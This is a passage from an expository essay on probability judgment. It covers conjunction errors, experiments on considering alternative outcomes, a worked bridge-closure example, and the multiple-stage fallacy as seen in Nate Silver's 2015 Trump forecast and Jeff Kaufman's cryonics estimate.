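The error rates are not comparable, because Tversky and Kahneman counted an error only if the combination got a higher estimate, whereas Arkes and colleagues usually counted equal estimates as well. Suppose a doctor gives the baby a 40% chance of turning and a 95% chance of a vaginal delivery after that. The product is 38%, and if the doctor rounds it to 40%, counting equal estimates makes this an error. But the same standard applied to both groups of obstetricians, so it does not explain why changing the order made so little difference.

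Chance could explain some of the gap between the studies. The study of doctors had fewer than 70 in each group, so it could have missed a true improvement of up to about 20 percentage points. It is much less likely to have missed an improvement of 34 points, like the fall from 65% to 31% among the students.

The tasks also differed in a way that fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation. Men over 55 and men who have had heart attacks are two groups, and men who fit both descriptions are the overlap. The obstetricians' second question was about babies that had already turned, so its answer was a conditional probability. The overall chance is the product of the two figures, so it can't be higher than either, but a doctor can't see this by picturing two overlapping groups.

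Some of the obstetricians may also have had a good reason for a high overall estimate. The survey named one position the baby might turn to, so a doctor who thought the baby could turn to a different position and still be born vaginally could reasonably give an overall chance above the product. The lung specialists had no comparable reason, and they made even more errors.

The most useful difference between both experiments and a full interrogation may be that the interrogation also combines the estimates. The doctors estimated the steps, but nobody told them to use the numbers, so they could still rely on a general impression of the case. If they had multiplied the steps, they could not have broken the rule. When Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the separate probabilities of drawing marbles, multiplication described their answers better. Forecasters who take a story apart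 should therefore use the calculation instead of their first impression.

That would make their estimates consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Obstetricians who read the same case put the baby's chance of turning anywhere from 2% to 93%, so most of their estimates must have been far from the truth.

### Considering another outcome

Someone questioning a story can also ask what might happen instead. Hirt and Markman tested this with 115 volunteers who knew about baseball. The volunteers read reports on the seven teams in a division, and most then explained in writing how the Montreal Expos might have won it. Some also explained how another team might have won. Finally, everyone estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

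| Victories explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the volunteer's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a victory by a plausible rival removed most or all of the effect. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that everyone expected to finish last, made no significant difference. Volunteers who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked another team, the Philadelphia Phillies, higher than those who had explained only an Expos win, apparently because they had begun to consider other possibilities without being asked.

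The exercise returned people to their starting point, which was not a very good estimate. Volunteers who had explained nothing gave the Expos 46%, but on average they ranked the Phillies, who went on to win, slightly higher. Giving the Phillies 46% as well would leave only 8% for the other five teams.

Considering a weak alternative can make the original outcome seem more likely. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the experiment with 228 students, using basketball teams. Explaining a victory by a strong rival, the Los Angeles Lakers, lowered students' estimates of the Portland Trail Blazers' chances. Explaining a victory by the weak Los Angeles Clippers raised those estimates above the level for students who had explained only a Portland victory. People seem to treat difficulty in explaining an alternative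 as a sign that the original outcome is likely.

In the same study, some students first named either two or eight possible winners of a football title or an award for television comedies. Those who named two found the task easier. They also gave Portland's basketball team a lower chance than those who named eight, but only among students with a low "need for structure", meaning a weaker preference for order and predictability.

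A related method is to write down arguments on both sides. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. For each question, people listed reasons for and against both answers and rated the strength of each reason. Hirt and Markman cite the study as evidence that considering the opposite reduces overconfidence.

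None of these experiments tests scenario interrogation as a whole, and no other published study seems to. Yudkowsky reports none. Researchers have studied thinking aloud and games that teach the conjunction rule, but neither requires people to ask how anyone knows each detail. A proper test would give each person a single scenario, as in the Istanbul experiment, and compare their answers with other people's estimates of the outcome alone. Until someone runs one, the case for the practice rests on arithmetic and mixed evidence about its parts.

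### A worked example

Suppose a city wants to know how likely it is that a bridge will close for at least a month next year. A ship has a probability of .02 of hitting the bridge, and a collision would close it with a probability of .30. A severe flood without a collision has a probability of .10 and would close the bridge with a probability of .05. All other routes to a closure add .004. These invented figures give the following result:

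| Route to a closure | Probability of the cause | Probability of a closure given the cause | Probability of both | Closures among 1,000 similar bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship hits the bridge | .02 | .30 | .006 | 6 |
| Severe flood, no collision | .10 | .05 | .005 | 5 |
| Anything else | | | .004 | 4 |
| Total | | | .015 | 15 |

If half of the collisions that close the bridge happen at night, adding that the ship hits the bridge at night lowers the story's probability to .003. That is half the probability of a closure after a collision at any hour, and a fifth of the probability of a closure from any cause.

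An official who starts with the story may get a very different answer. A ship losing power in the dark is easy to picture, and the official may be thinking mainly about how likely a collision is to close the bridge, which is .30. Suppose the official estimates .03 for the story and then .02 for a closure from any cause. These estimates break the conjunction rule. Raising the second to .03 would satisfy the rule, but it would be twice the correct figure. The mistake is in the estimate for the story, and raising the second estimate to match makes that one less accurate too.

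Questioning the details would expose the mistake. If half of these collisions happen at night, an estimate of .03 for the story implies .06 for closures after a collision at any hour. Since only 30% of collisions close the bridge, the probability of a collision would have to be .06/.30, or .20, which is one collision every five years. The official can check that figure against the harbour's records. Dividing the original .03 by four instead would give .0075, which is still two and a half times too high.

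### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a story into stages can also make it seem much too improbable. In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number.

Suppose a treaty will take effect only if five countries ratify it, and each country, considered separately, has a 50% chance of doing so. Multiplying .5 by itself five times gives .03. But the countries have similar concerns, so if one ratifies the treaty, the others are more likely to. If each later country has a probability of .8 given that the earlier ones have ratified, the calculation is

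.5 × .8 × .8 × .8 × .8 = .20

The answer is more than six times as high. The 50% estimates for each country may be correct, but multiplying them treats the five decisions as independent.

Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

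By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. A 75% chance would require something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of winning the convention with them. Yudkowsky points out that such numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

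Trump won the nomination, but one result cannot show that 2% was too low. The March prices are not conclusive either, because by then traders knew how Trump had won the earlier stages, not just that he had. But Silver came to see the forecast as a mistake. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's team had initially compared Trump to weak earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. A MetaFilter post, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), quotes Silver as writing that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Fairly small changes to the stage estimates would have produced such a figure, since six stages at 73% each give 15%.

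Yudkowsky gives several reasons why such calculations come out too low. People may multiply separate probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who try to use conditional probabilities may not adjust them enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is less persuasive than seeing it happen. People also avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

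The marble experiment in Basel shows how much this last habit could matter. Estimates there averaged .83 for an event with a probability of .95. The probability that five independent events of that kind all happen is .77, but multiplying five estimates of .83 gives .39.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, goes further, claiming that the method gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities. The marble results suggest that the direction of the error depends on how likely the steps are. The same students gave an average estimate of .24 for an event with a probability of .05. Two such independent events have a joint probability of .0025, but multiplying the estimates gives .058. The method will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of a story made of likely steps and overestimate that of a story made of unlikely ones.

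Yudkowsky most harshly criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps going well and adjust fully for that. He also admitted that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that their combined probability was 75%.

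Kaufman still thinks the method is useful, because it makes people consider everything that has to go right. In a discussion on his Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament team, said that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Businesses also use it successfully to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. Their case is easier than most, because a company can measure the conditional probabilities directly by counting how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Nobody can do that for a treaty or a single election campaign. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method's successes and failures, which would be better evidence than either side's anecdotes.

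### Other routes to the same outcome

Correctly multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome, but there may be other routes. An official who works through the collision story will get .006, but would be wrong to report this as the probability that the bridge will close. That probability is .015, because floods and other causes can also close it.

People seem especially likely to forget other causes when they reason forwards, from cause to effect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports one study with medical professionals and two with undergraduates, in which participants neglected other causes when they judged the probability of an effect given its cause, but not when they judged the probability of a cause given its effect.

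The official could therefore also reason backwards, by supposing that the bridge has closed and asking how likely it is that a ship hit it. In this example the answer is .006/.015, or 40%. Someone who gave this answer and judged the collision story at .006 could divide .006 by 40% to get .015, the probability that the bridge closes. The method is sensitive to mistakes, since an answer of 20% would double the result to .03, and the studies did not test it as a remedy for conjunction errors. But any answer well below 100% is a reminder that the story covers only some of the ways the bridge could close.

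Sports fans sometimes consider several ways an outcome could happen without being prompted. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a fan reasons that a team will reach the playoffs if it beats team B, or if team B loses to both C and D. Because either route is enough, the outcome is more probable than it would be with only one.

A reader of *Burdensome Details* points out that people who write detailed stories about the future often mean them as examples of the kind of thing that will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it can still illustrate the dangers of reckless experiments. To judge how dangerous such experiments are, we have to consider the other ways they could go wrong, and we learn little about those by showing that this particular story is improbable.

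Listing more routes means imagining more scenarios, which can inflate the estimate for each of them. The official should therefore estimate the chance that the bridge stays open just as carefully, and check that the two probabilities add up to 1. If the probability of a closure during the year is .015, the probability of no closure should be .985.
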